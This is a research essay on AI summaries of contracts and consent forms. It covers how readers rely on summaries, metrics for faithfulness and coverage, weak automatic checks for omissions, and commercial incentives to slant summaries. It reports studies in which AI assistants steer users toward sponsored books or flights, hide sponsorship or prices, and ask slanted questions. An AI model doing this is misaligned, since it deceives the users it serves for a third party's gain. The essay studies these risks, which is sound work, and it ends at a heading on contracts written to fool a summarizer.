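Most of the evidence comes from web searches. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results were less likely to click on the links. The 30 participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available. They also felt slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. The comparison with contracts is loose, because a contract binds the person who signs it, while someone searching the web may need only a quick answer.

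TermSight shows that a summary can also lead people to the source document. Nineteen of the 20 participants clicked on summaries to read the original text, with an average of 17 clicks in ten minutes. But the participants were paid to read, and the original text was always on the screen. A chatbot's summary of a pasted contract may have no links to the clauses it describes.

Even careful readers may stop checking summaries against the original text. One TermSight participant compared the two at first, decided the summaries were good, and relied on them much more for the rest of the session. Checking early is a sensible way to judge a tool, but it won't catch later errors.

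### Do readers notice mistakes?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice a planted error or omission in a summary of terms before agreeing to them. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested whether people would detect errors that researchers had put into AI-written plans for writing tasks. The study didn't involve consent.

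*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where staff used an AI tool to help turn news into short videos. An editor found 15 major errors in the results and traced 11 of them to the AI. The staff had accepted these errors and filmed videos that contained them, even though this was their area of expertise. People reading a contract usually know less about the subject and are probably no more careful, so they may also miss errors in an AI summary.

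Readers can notice some problems without reading the policy. For example, the chat's reassuring tone irritated three PRISMe participants. Omissions are harder to spot. In the preliminary study for TermSight, three people read policies that began with the company's own summary, and all three concluded that the summary had left out key details. One found that the company could close an account for no reason, which the summary hadn't mentioned. They discovered these omissions only because they went on to read the policy, as the researchers had asked.

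Some people may not realize they are reading an AI summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants were wrong about whether they had seen one. The label was in small print, and someone who misses it has less reason to check the text.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving each parent the daycare contract with an accurate summary, a summary that omits the waiver, a summary that falsely says they can sue, or no summary. They could then record who opens the contract, who signs, what each parent believes about suing and how sure they are. The most useful comparison would be between parents whose summary omits the waiver and parents with no summary. If the first group opened the contract less often and more of them wrongly believed they could sue, the summary would have left them less informed than having none.

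## How can the fidelity of a summary be measured?

To score a summary, someone has to list the claims in the summary and the relevant terms in the source document. The claims determine the summary's faithfulness, and the terms determine its coverage:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

weighted coverage = Σwᵢcᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of term i, and cᵢ is 1 if the summary conveys the term and 0 if it doesn't. A scorer can give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a form that lists liver failure but leaves out how likely it is. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives plain coverage, the share of terms the summary conveys.

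Suppose the daycare contract has ten terms. The waiver and an automatic one-year renewal each have a weight of 5, and eight minor terms, such as the opening hours, each have a weight of 1, for a total of 18. The table shows scores for three possible summaries, assuming that each term takes one claim to state.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Plain coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the eight minor terms | 100% | 80% | 44% |
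| Only the two major terms | 100% | 20% | 56% |
| All ten terms and two invented ones | 83% | 100% | 100% |

A parent who read a summary of only the eight minor terms would see nothing false but would miss the waiver. Faithfulness doesn't measure this omission, because it depends only on what the summary contains, and plain coverage is high because the summary includes eight of the ten terms. Weighted coverage is lower for this summary than for one of the two major terms, but that depends on the weights. If each major term had a weight of 3 instead of 5, the summary of minor terms would score higher, at 57% to 43%. Coverage also doesn't penalize invented terms, so a fair test has to report it alongside faithfulness.

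Faithfulness depends on what counts as support. A correct explanation of arbitration is useful even if the contract doesn't include one. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 examples of AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. Those for patients tended to score slightly lower than the rest, possibly because plain language requires more paraphrasing and inference. Unless scorers count helpful explanations separately from invented claims, they will favor summaries that copy the legal wording.

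Average scores can also make a summarizer look safer than it is. A summarizer that omits each material term 3% of the time covers 97% of them on average. But if a contract has 20 material terms and the omissions are independent, the chance that a summary includes all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. For 95% of summaries to be complete, the omission rate would have to be about 0.26% per term. Real omissions probably aren't independent, since a summarizer may drop several terms from the same difficult section. More summaries would then be complete at the same omission rate, but the incomplete ones would be missing more terms on average.

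### What automatic checks miss

Scoring summaries by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Suppose the daycare clause reads "Parents give up the right to sue the center if careless staff injure their child." One summary changes "give up" to "keep". Another reads "You can't take us to court over an accident, even if it was our employee's fault."

The oldest automatic checks count shared words. ROUGE, for many years the standard metric for summaries, compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. Counting shared words would rank the false summary with "keep" above the accurate paraphrase, because the paraphrase shares almost no words with the clause.

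A newer approach converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. This works poorly for summaries, which are supposed to leave things out. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested it on 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated for factual consistency. The correlation between similarity and the experts' ratings was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation fell to 0.02 with a model trained to be more sensitive to facts, probably because faithful summaries scored lower for being short.

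Entailment checks use a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The model checks faithfulness by judging whether the clause implies the summary's sentence, and coverage by judging whether the summary implies the clause. A good model would reject "keep" and accept the paraphrase. But software that compares sentences with one passage at a time can approve "Parents can cancel at any time" based on section 4 and miss the exception in section 19.

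In question answering, software writes questions about the contract, answers them from both the summary and the contract, and compares the answers. If the question is "Can parents sue the center over an injury?", a wrong answer from the summary suggests a false statement, and no answer suggests an omission. The method can't detect an omission that none of the questions cover. If the software writes questions only about fees and opening hours, a summary that covers only those will score well.

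Atomic-fact checking splits a text into statements that each make a single claim. To measure faithfulness, a checker splits the summary and checks each statement against the contract. To measure coverage, the checker splits the contract and looks for each statement in the summary. The results show which claims are wrong or missing. But the splitting can introduce errors. For example, "You can cancel free of charge within 14 days if your child hasn't started" might become three statements, one of which, "You can cancel free of charge", is false by itself.

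*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) compared several checks on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair conveyed a particular fact, and the other was a copy with that fact removed. Each check's score was the chance that it would rate an incomplete summary as more suspicious than a complete one, so guessing would score 0.5. Looking for the exact wording scored 0.512, counting shared words scored 0.609, and an entailment check on the single fact scored 0.640. These results are poor, especially since these three checks were given the fact to look for.

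Their own method keeps the summary the same and changes the fact in the source document, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds". It then measures how much less probable the summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, X the original document and X′ the altered one. ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the summary's tokens. If the summary conveys the fact, changing the fact in the document should make the summary less probable and Δ larger. If the summary omits it, Δ should be close to zero. When it averaged over several changes to each fact, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four open models. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the probability. After the researchers adjusted for this, the scores of a simpler version that changed each fact only once fell to about 0.6.

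### Can a second model find what is missing?

Many companies now use an LLM judge, a second language model that checks the output of the first. It is cheap to run and can produce a written explanation of its verdict. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) is the most thorough test of whether such judges detect omissions. It covers the notes that AI "scribes" generate from the audio of medical consultations. In three earlier audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

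The researchers needed notes whose omissions they knew. They couldn't use doctors' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they checked differed in some material way from the transcript of the consultation. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the doctor's note to match. They then made flawed copies of the corrected notes, which gave them 500 pairs. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. Researchers who test contract summaries against a lawyer's summary can expect the lawyer's summary to have similar flaws.

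Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, all using a model from OpenAI's GPT family. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its complete counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would again score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

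Half of the versions had no instruction to look for missing information, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising. But the versions with that instruction did only slightly better, at 0.54 to 0.63. The judge the researchers use in their own commercial evaluations scored 0.52.

Outside an experiment, a judge must decide whether to flag a single note without a complete copy to compare it with. The version of the judge that scored highest on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

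Rewording the instructions, whether by hand or with software, didn't solve the problem. Letting the judge reason before answering helped more. On a smaller set of pairs, it raised one version's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The main results come from judges that didn't reason first, so they may understate what a 2026 model can do. But reasoning also improved scores on added and altered content, so the gap between those scores and the omission scores remained. A Gemini model given two of the same prompts scored about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions.

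DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness in AI models used to judge medical chatbots' answers. They compared three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini from August 2025, with clinicians. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was a missing list of conditions such as preeclampsia. Counting only matching verdicts would therefore overstate how well a model judges completeness.

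The weakness also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models review answer keys with planted errors. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A wrong answer is already on the page, whereas a reviewer has to think of a missing one to notice its absence. If an automatic reviewer of consent summaries removes doubtful statements but rarely adds missing terms, each round of review could make the summary more faithful but less complete.

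### AbsenceBench

Omissions should be easiest to find when a model has both the original and the shortened text, and the remaining wording is identical. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by deleting about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then asking 14 models to list what was missing. The F1 score combines the share of missing items that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, with 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and only 30.9% on code.

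When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. They suggest that models do worse with deleted lines because a missing line leaves nothing for the attention mechanism to give weight to. As evidence, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. Markers can't help with real summaries, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

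The 2025 scores are out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun in which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers, and either 23% or 45% on code, depending on the prompt. In the code test, the model found nearly all the missing lines but also listed many that weren't missing. The comparison with the 2025 scores isn't exact, because the researchers split the task into batches and repeated those that failed. Still, the rerun suggests that newer models can find literal gaps in ordinary text when the task is well organized. A consent summary is harder to check because it rewords everything and deliberately leaves out most of the source.

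### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, instead of asking a judge whether anything was missing. A second step removed weak items and graded the remaining facts by seriousness, and the judge then checked whether the note contained each one. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. When the omitted fact was critical, it caught 39.7%.

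Giving the judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. How the system combined the verdicts also mattered. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. In one test, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cutoff on the coverage score caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A contract summary that omits the daycare waiver could likewise pass a coverage cutoff.

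The researchers also used a single prompt to make a model list the facts and check them in one step. When allowed to reason, the model caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This method cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the longer process, but it gave only a score, whereas the longer process named the missing fact.

When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the longer process caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four. Some of these omissions matter less, since a reader could still find the fact. But it was usually under another heading, where a hurried doctor might not look.

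The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, so the detection rates may be higher than they would be elsewhere. On 261 notes from real AI scribes, the longer process flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but its false alarm rate rose to 22.4%. The single prompt's false alarm rate rose to 44.2%. After the researchers reset its threshold for real notes, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with a 5.2% false alarm rate. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that earlier reviewers had missed.

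### What does a passed check tell the reader?

A company might tell users that an automatic check has approved a summary. How reassuring that should be depends on how common omissions are, as well as on the quality of the check:

risk after passing = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of summaries with an omission before the check, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of complete summaries that it wrongly flags. Suppose p is 20% and the check performs as well as Fox and colleagues' longer process, with a d of 24.6% and an f of 2.7%.

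Of 1,000 summaries, 200 have an omission. The check catches about 49 of these and passes the other 151. It also flags about 22 of the 800 complete summaries and passes the other 778. Of the 929 approved summaries, 151 have an omission, so the risk that a summary has one falls only from 20% before the check to about 16% after it. With the single prompt's higher detection rate, the risk would fall to about 14%.

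A flag is much more informative than a pass. About 49 of the 71 flagged summaries (69%) have an omission, so checking them by hand wastes little time. But labeling the others "AI-checked" could do harm if readers took the label as a reason not to open the contract. The check would have to catch about 80% of omissions to reduce the risk of an omission among approved summaries to 5% without more false alarms.

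Human reviewers may not reach that level either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and a similar share of planted errors. The large gap between detection rates for omissions and errors may therefore be specific to AI judges.

### Who decides what is important?

Both weighted coverage and the rule about critical facts require someone to grade importance. Fox and colleagues measured how well graders agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

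κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models grading the same medical details without detailed instructions reached only 0.177. With a written guide to the grades, two models reached 0.662. The comparison used different pairs of models and different items, so the guide may not explain the whole improvement. Two clinicians also used the guide on separate sets of findings. Of their 32 grades, 25 matched the study's exactly, and none was more than one grade away.

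A written guide makes grades consistent, but the grades may still not reflect what patients care about. Two lawyers could agree that a clause on outside snacks is minor, while the parent of a child with a severe allergy would want to know about it. Experts can set default weights, and surveys like those Ayres and Schwartz proposed could identify the terms that surprise people, but some weights have to come from the individual reader.

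Weighting criteria by importance sometimes makes little difference. DeLucia and colleagues scored medical answers against criteria written by doctors and found that the weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.993. This is probably because the doctors had left trivial items off their lists. Contracts contain many trivial terms, and an unweighted score would reward a summary for including them. Even when the correlation is high across more than a thousand answers, an occasional answer can still leave out the most important item.

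Another approach is to learn which details matter from summaries that people have already written. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) did this with the records of 5,000 hospital stays. GPT-5 Mini compared 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes with clinicians' summaries of those stays. The researchers used the results to train a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would include. They worked with whole sentences because splitting notes into atomic facts can drop or change details.

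To check a new AI summary, their system, also called OmitEHR, ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then looks for each one in the summary, and the system flags any that are missing. Because the number of sentences is fixed, a check costs 3 to 13 cents however long the record is.

Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from each summary, 250 in all. Of these, 56.4% were meaningful according to at least one clinician and 28.4% according to both. The figures were lower, 33.2% and 6.8%, for a system that used GPT-5 Mini to judge importance. OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries.

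The clinicians disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 flags, almost as many as the 71 that both confirmed. Nobody read the full records to find omissions that OmitEHR had missed, so the study measured how many flags were right but not what share of omissions OmitEHR caught. The reviewers may also have been too ready to agree, because every item was a suspected omission and came with a short AI-written explanation of its context.

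A model trained on past summaries learns what clinicians usually include, but the court in *Canterbury* rejected professional custom as the test of what a patient should hear. If doctors have rarely mentioned a risk that patients care about, the model will learn to treat that risk as unimportant.

*CARE* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to medical summaries. It scores each sentence for importance and coverage, then uses labeled examples to choose thresholds that keep the expected error below a user-set limit. This guarantee depends on correct labels and on new documents resembling the examples, so a hospital couldn't assume that thresholds set on discharge summaries would work for surgical consent forms.

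### Testing summaries of consent documents

No published study seems to have tested these omission checks on contracts or privacy policies. The nearest legal evidence is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which used Korean court decisions. In one task, models read a decision and judged whether a summary of it was correct. The researchers had made some of the summaries wrong by removing something essential. Across 13 models and several legal tasks, omission was one of the main weaknesses.

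It is hard to predict whether results from clinical notes will carry over to contracts. Contracts are easier to check in some ways, since they are already in writing and usually have numbered clauses. A checker can go through the clauses one by one instead of extracting facts from a conversation. But a contract's clauses modify one another, so a summary can mention a right and omit the exception that removes it. Contract summaries are also much shorter relative to their sources than clinical notes are. Fox and colleagues built a simple check that looked for about 62 facts in each note, and it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. A similar check for every clause of a lease would flag every 250-word summary.

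A good test would start with the material terms. For a set of leases, two housing lawyers could independently list the terms in each one, keeping every right together with its exceptions. Tenants and lawyers would then weight the terms using a written guide, and the researchers would report how closely the weights agreed. They should finish all of this before anyone sees an AI summary, so that the summaries don't influence the list. Most of the leases should be private, since published contracts may be in the models' training data.

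The researchers would then have each model summarize every lease several times, using the short prompts people actually type, and record the model, date, prompt and length of each summary. Reviewers would mark every claim as supported, unsupported or a helpful explanation, and every material term as conveyed, partly conveyed or missing. The results should include faithfulness and weighted coverage, but the most useful figure for a tenant would be the share of summaries that omit at least one material term. It would also help to report whether the errors tend to make the lease look better or worse than it is.

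To test automatic checkers, the researchers could take summaries that reviewers had confirmed were complete, remove one material term from some and change a term in others. They should include cases in which the summary still states the removed term in full elsewhere, since both of Fox and colleagues' methods missed nearly all of these. They should choose the flagging thresholds on one set of leases and measure detection and false alarms on another, including unedited AI summaries.

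The test would have to be large. If a summarizer conveys a particular term in all 100 independent summaries, its true omission rate for that term could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 summaries with no omissions.

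## How do incentives shape a summary supplied by an interested party?

In January 2026, Docusign launched AI summaries for people about to sign an agreement on its platform, along with a chat feature that answers questions about the agreement. Docusign's January 13 announcement lists both features under the heading "Drive Conversion". Conversion is a marketing term for the share of people who complete a step, in this case signing.

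Docusign is an intermediary, but only senders pay it. Chief executive Allan Thygesen said on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* on February 2, 2026, that businesses pay to send documents, while signers "don't pay us anything". The sender's side also controls whether summaries appear. In *How To Disable AI Summary?* (bdwilliams, 2025), a thread on Docusign's user forum about an earlier version, a signer asked how to remove the summary prompt. A moderator replied that only account administrators could change the setting, but signers could opt out by not clicking the button.

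Docusign argues that signers benefit too. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Docusign cites, nearly 60% said they had agreed to terms they didn't fully understand, and nearly 75% said an AI summary would make them more confident. Thygesen said that people who ought to consult a lawyer usually just sign. He thought the summaries were an improvement on that and that it would be "a dereliction of duty" not to provide them. The argument is reasonable for people who would otherwise read nothing. But the 75% figure measures expected confidence rather than understanding, and the TermSight participants felt better informed without scoring any higher on a quiz.

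The interviewer asked whether a signer could sue Docusign over an inaccurate summary of a clause. Thygesen said the company had become comfortable with its disclaimers and presents the summaries as assistance rather than legal advice. He also said Docusign needed "a ton of guardrails" against people claiming they had relied on a summary, and called the problem "a tricky one". In effect, Docusign is telling signers that the summary should make them more confident, but that they shouldn't depend on it.

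There is no public evidence that Docusign slants its summaries toward senders, and the company has reasons not to. Thygesen said that companies choose Docusign partly because the people who receive their documents trust it. Some senders also want signers to read everything. In the comments on *Docusign Iris* (leah.breen, 2025), a forum post about the company's AI, one sender worried that a summary would give signers an excuse for not reading the document. A moderator answered that senders could turn the feature off or review the AI's output before signers saw it. Such a review could catch errors, but the reviewer works for the side that wants the signature.

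Windows Central's *Would you trust AI to read a contract before you signed?* quotes a Docusign product executive as saying that the new features can "eliminate signer hesitation". The reporter wondered whether hesitation was bad. That depends on its cause. Some people hesitate because they can't understand a harmless clause, and a good summary helps both them and the sender. Others hesitate because they have noticed a clause that should worry them. A company that measures only how many people sign can't tell the two groups apart, and will count a summary as a success if both sign.

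Summaries could therefore become slanted without anyone intending it, for example if a platform tried several styles and kept the one that produced the most signatures. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something similar by training two small open models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Although they told the models to stay truthful, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for one model and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for the other. The increases were small, and the version with the 1.43% rate barely sold more than before. But the researchers counted only misrepresentations, and a summarizer can please a sender in easier ways than misstating a clause.

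### Steering without a false statement

Suppose an apartment lease sets the rent at $1,800 a month, allows pets and includes the use of a gym. It charges $3,600 for leaving early and renews for a full year unless the tenant gives 90 days' notice. Here are two summaries:

- "Your rent is $1,800 a month. Pets are welcome, and you can use the gym. The lease renews automatically, so you won't need to reapply."
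- "Leaving early costs $3,600. The lease renews for a full year unless you give 90 days' notice. Rent is $1,800 a month, and pets are allowed."

Both summaries are accurate. A landlord could defend every sentence of the first, but it leaves out the exit fee and the notice period, starts with what the tenant already knows, and presents the automatic renewal as a convenience.

A chatbot can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. The customer answers truthfully but never gets to mention a feature they care about more, so the assistant can recommend the sponsored product while faithfully following the customer's answers. In a test with simulated shoppers, an explicit instruction to steer through questions affected the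 assistant's behavior, but a mild commercial instruction did not. For the lease, the equivalent would be asking whether the tenant has a pet but not whether they might move within a year.

Persuaders who are free to lie seldom limit themselves to misleading truths. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to get someone to choose a particular answer. They used misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%). Unlike those persuaders, a company can face legal claims over a false statement, so it has more reason to stick to the truth and choose which parts to mention.

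### How a summary could double the number of signatures

Even readers who know exactly how a summarizer works can end up no better off for using it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed why in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case in order to persuade a judge. Their numerical example also applies to contracts.

Suppose 1,000 people each receive a contract, and 300 of the contracts are good for the recipient. A good contract benefits the signer as much as a bad one harms them, so signing makes sense if the contract has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without a summary the chance is 30%, so nobody signs. If a summarizer reassures people about the good contracts and warns them about the bad ones, the 300 people with good contracts sign.

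A summarizer that wants more signatures can reassure people about all 300 good contracts and also about 300 of the 700 bad ones, or roughly 43%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reassured person has a good contract:

P(good | reassured) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43) ≈ 0.5

That is just enough to make signing reasonable, so all 600 sign. In the table, each good contract signed counts as +1 for the signers and each bad one as −1.

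| Summarizer | Good contracts signed | Bad contracts signed | Share who sign | Net benefit to signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Reassures about good contracts only | 300 | 0 | 30% | +300 |
| Also reassures about 43% of bad ones | 300 | 300 | 60% | 0 |
| Reassures about everything, and people believe it | 300 | 700 | 100% | −400 |

The people in the third row know that the summarizer sometimes reassures them about bad contracts, and they reason correctly. On average, they are still no better off than they would be with no summary. The party that wants signatures gets all the benefit of the information.

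If p is the share of good contracts and t is how sure people need to be before they sign, the summarizer can get at most a share p ÷ t of people to sign, as long as p is smaller than t. People with more to lose will want to be surer. If people needed to be 75% sure, the summarizer could reassure them about only one bad contract in seven, and 40% would sign instead of 60%.

A summary can reassure readers without including a false statement. For example, it could list a bad contract's pleasant terms, as the first summary of the lease does.

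Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader commits to a rule and that the audience knows the rule. The first assumption suits software that applies the same instructions to every contract, probably better than it suits a salesperson who improvises. The second is less realistic, because signers don't see the summarizer's instructions or its record on bad contracts. If they trust the summarizer anyway, the outcome could be closer to the last row.

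### Won't readers suspect what is missing?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a more optimistic argument in 1981. If sellers can stay silent but can't lie, skeptical buyers will assume the worst about whatever a seller doesn't mention, so sellers will have to disclose almost everything.

Suppose four landlords charge $0, $50, $100 and $200 for leaving early. If none of them mentions the fee, tenants expect the average, $87.50. The landlords who charge $0 and $50 can look better by disclosing their fees, so they do. Tenants now expect the two silent landlords to charge $150 on average, which gives the one who charges $100 a reason to disclose as well. Only the $200 landlord stays silent, so tenants can infer that a silent landlord charges the highest fee.

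Readers can draw conclusions from an omission only if they notice it. A tenant who has never heard of an early-exit fee won't wonder why the summary doesn't mention one. Even an experienced tenant can't infer much, because a summary has to leave out most of a long document. The omission might mean that the fee is high, that there isn't one, or that the summarizer ran out of space. Tenants may also blame an omission on the limits of AI rather than on a choice by the landlord, and so think no worse of the lease.

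Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires readers to be suspicious of gaps in a summary, and many aren't. Ayres and Schwartz's "term optimism" is the opposite tendency, to assume that a missing term is better than the one in the contract. Competition may be weak, too. A tenant who has already chosen an apartment and paid an application fee is no longer comparing landlords.

A fixed list of questions would make omissions easier to notice. If every lease summary had a line for the cost of leaving early, a blank would look suspicious, and "none" would be a false statement if there were a fee. The list wouldn't help with unusual terms that nobody had thought to include.

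### What do models do when they write for one side?

No published experiment seems to have given a model a commercial instruction and then asked it to summarize a consumer contract. The nearest test is *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025), which had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarize 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court. The models wrote either with no assigned role or as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side.

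The summaries written for a lawyer included fewer of the facts in the decision than the neutral ones did, even though o1's were almost twice as long. To see whether the missing facts were the inconvenient ones, Cho and colleagues used a simple measure:

slant = share of favorable facts included − share of unfavorable facts included

Defense lawyers' summaries slanted toward the defendant by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on which AI judge labeled the facts. But summaries with no assigned role slanted the same way by nearly 5 points. By this measure, writing for the defense didn't make the selection of facts more one-sided.

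Three people with Swiss legal training reached a different conclusion. They reviewed summaries of ten of the cases and overwhelmingly judged that the lawyers' versions favored the client. The difference is probably because the model was instructed to argue for the client and rebut the other side, so a summary could be partisan without a lopsided choice of facts. A seller would want something more discreet than a legal argument, but the result suggests that an automatic count of favorable and unfavorable terms could miss a slant that people notice easily.

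The best evidence on commercial instructions comes from a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these books were no better or worse than the rest.

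When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, an increase that could have been due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. In this setting, the chatbot's descriptions mattered much more than the order of the books.

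Salvi and colleagues found that the models rarely made things up. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often added caveats to the unsponsored ones. Adding these caveats and describing the unsponsored books flatly were the two tactics most closely associated with success. The researchers call this "selective neglect". They didn't assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the success.

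The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled each one "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the researchers instead told the models to hide what they were doing, the figure fell to 40.7%, but people were also worse at identifying the promoted books.

Choosing a cheap book is different from signing a lease. People have less reason to resist persuasion when any of the books would do, and a signer often has only one contract to consider, so a summarizer can't disparage the alternatives. The summarizer could still describe the building's gym at length and mention the exit fee in five words. The results for labels are the most worrying for consent, because they suggest that a label such as "This summary comes from your landlord" might not make tenants much more careful.

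An AI summary can be slanted without a commercial motive behind it. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), a study of 27 models, found that AI summaries of news articles often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission, than summaries written by people, even though nobody had told the models to promote anything. To find out whether a sender's instructions affect the slant, researchers would have to compare the same model's summaries of the same contracts with and without those instructions.

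### Are independent chatbots neutral?

People who paste a lease into their own chatbot avoid the landlord's summarizer, but the company behind the chatbot has interests too. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT shows ads below its answers for some users, while Google can also place them within its AI Overviews. The ads are generally labeled. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. None of this shows that ads change how a chatbot summarizes a contract.

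The conflict is more direct when an assistant's owner earns a commission if the user signs. A travel or insurance site might use one assistant to recommend an offer and explain its terms. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require them to favor certain airlines. When a similar flight was available at about half the price, 18 of the models still recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

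Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. In a second test, users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored one anyway. When they did, on average they failed to make the sponsorship clear 65% of the time and concealed the price 21% of the time. The models were therefore fairly reliable on facts about the flights, but they often didn't make clear the sponsorship that would have led users to question the advice.

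To see how much the size of the commission mattered, the researchers fitted this equation to the models' choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ) ÷ w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. A model's basic preference for the sponsored flight is α, while β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the user's costs and the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's finances, but they responded less consistently to commissions of 1%, 10% or 20%. This may be partly because many already recommended the sponsored flight so often. If the instruction to favor a sponsor matters more than the size of the commission, capping commissions might not help much.

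Disclosing an interest doesn't always keep it from shaping a summary. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of AI business advice, describes models that openly mention an executive's bonus and then treat earning it as a business reason for a decision, rather than as an interest to set aside. A summarizer could disclose that a platform earns more when people sign and still present signing quickly as an advantage.

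### Contracts written to fool a summarizer

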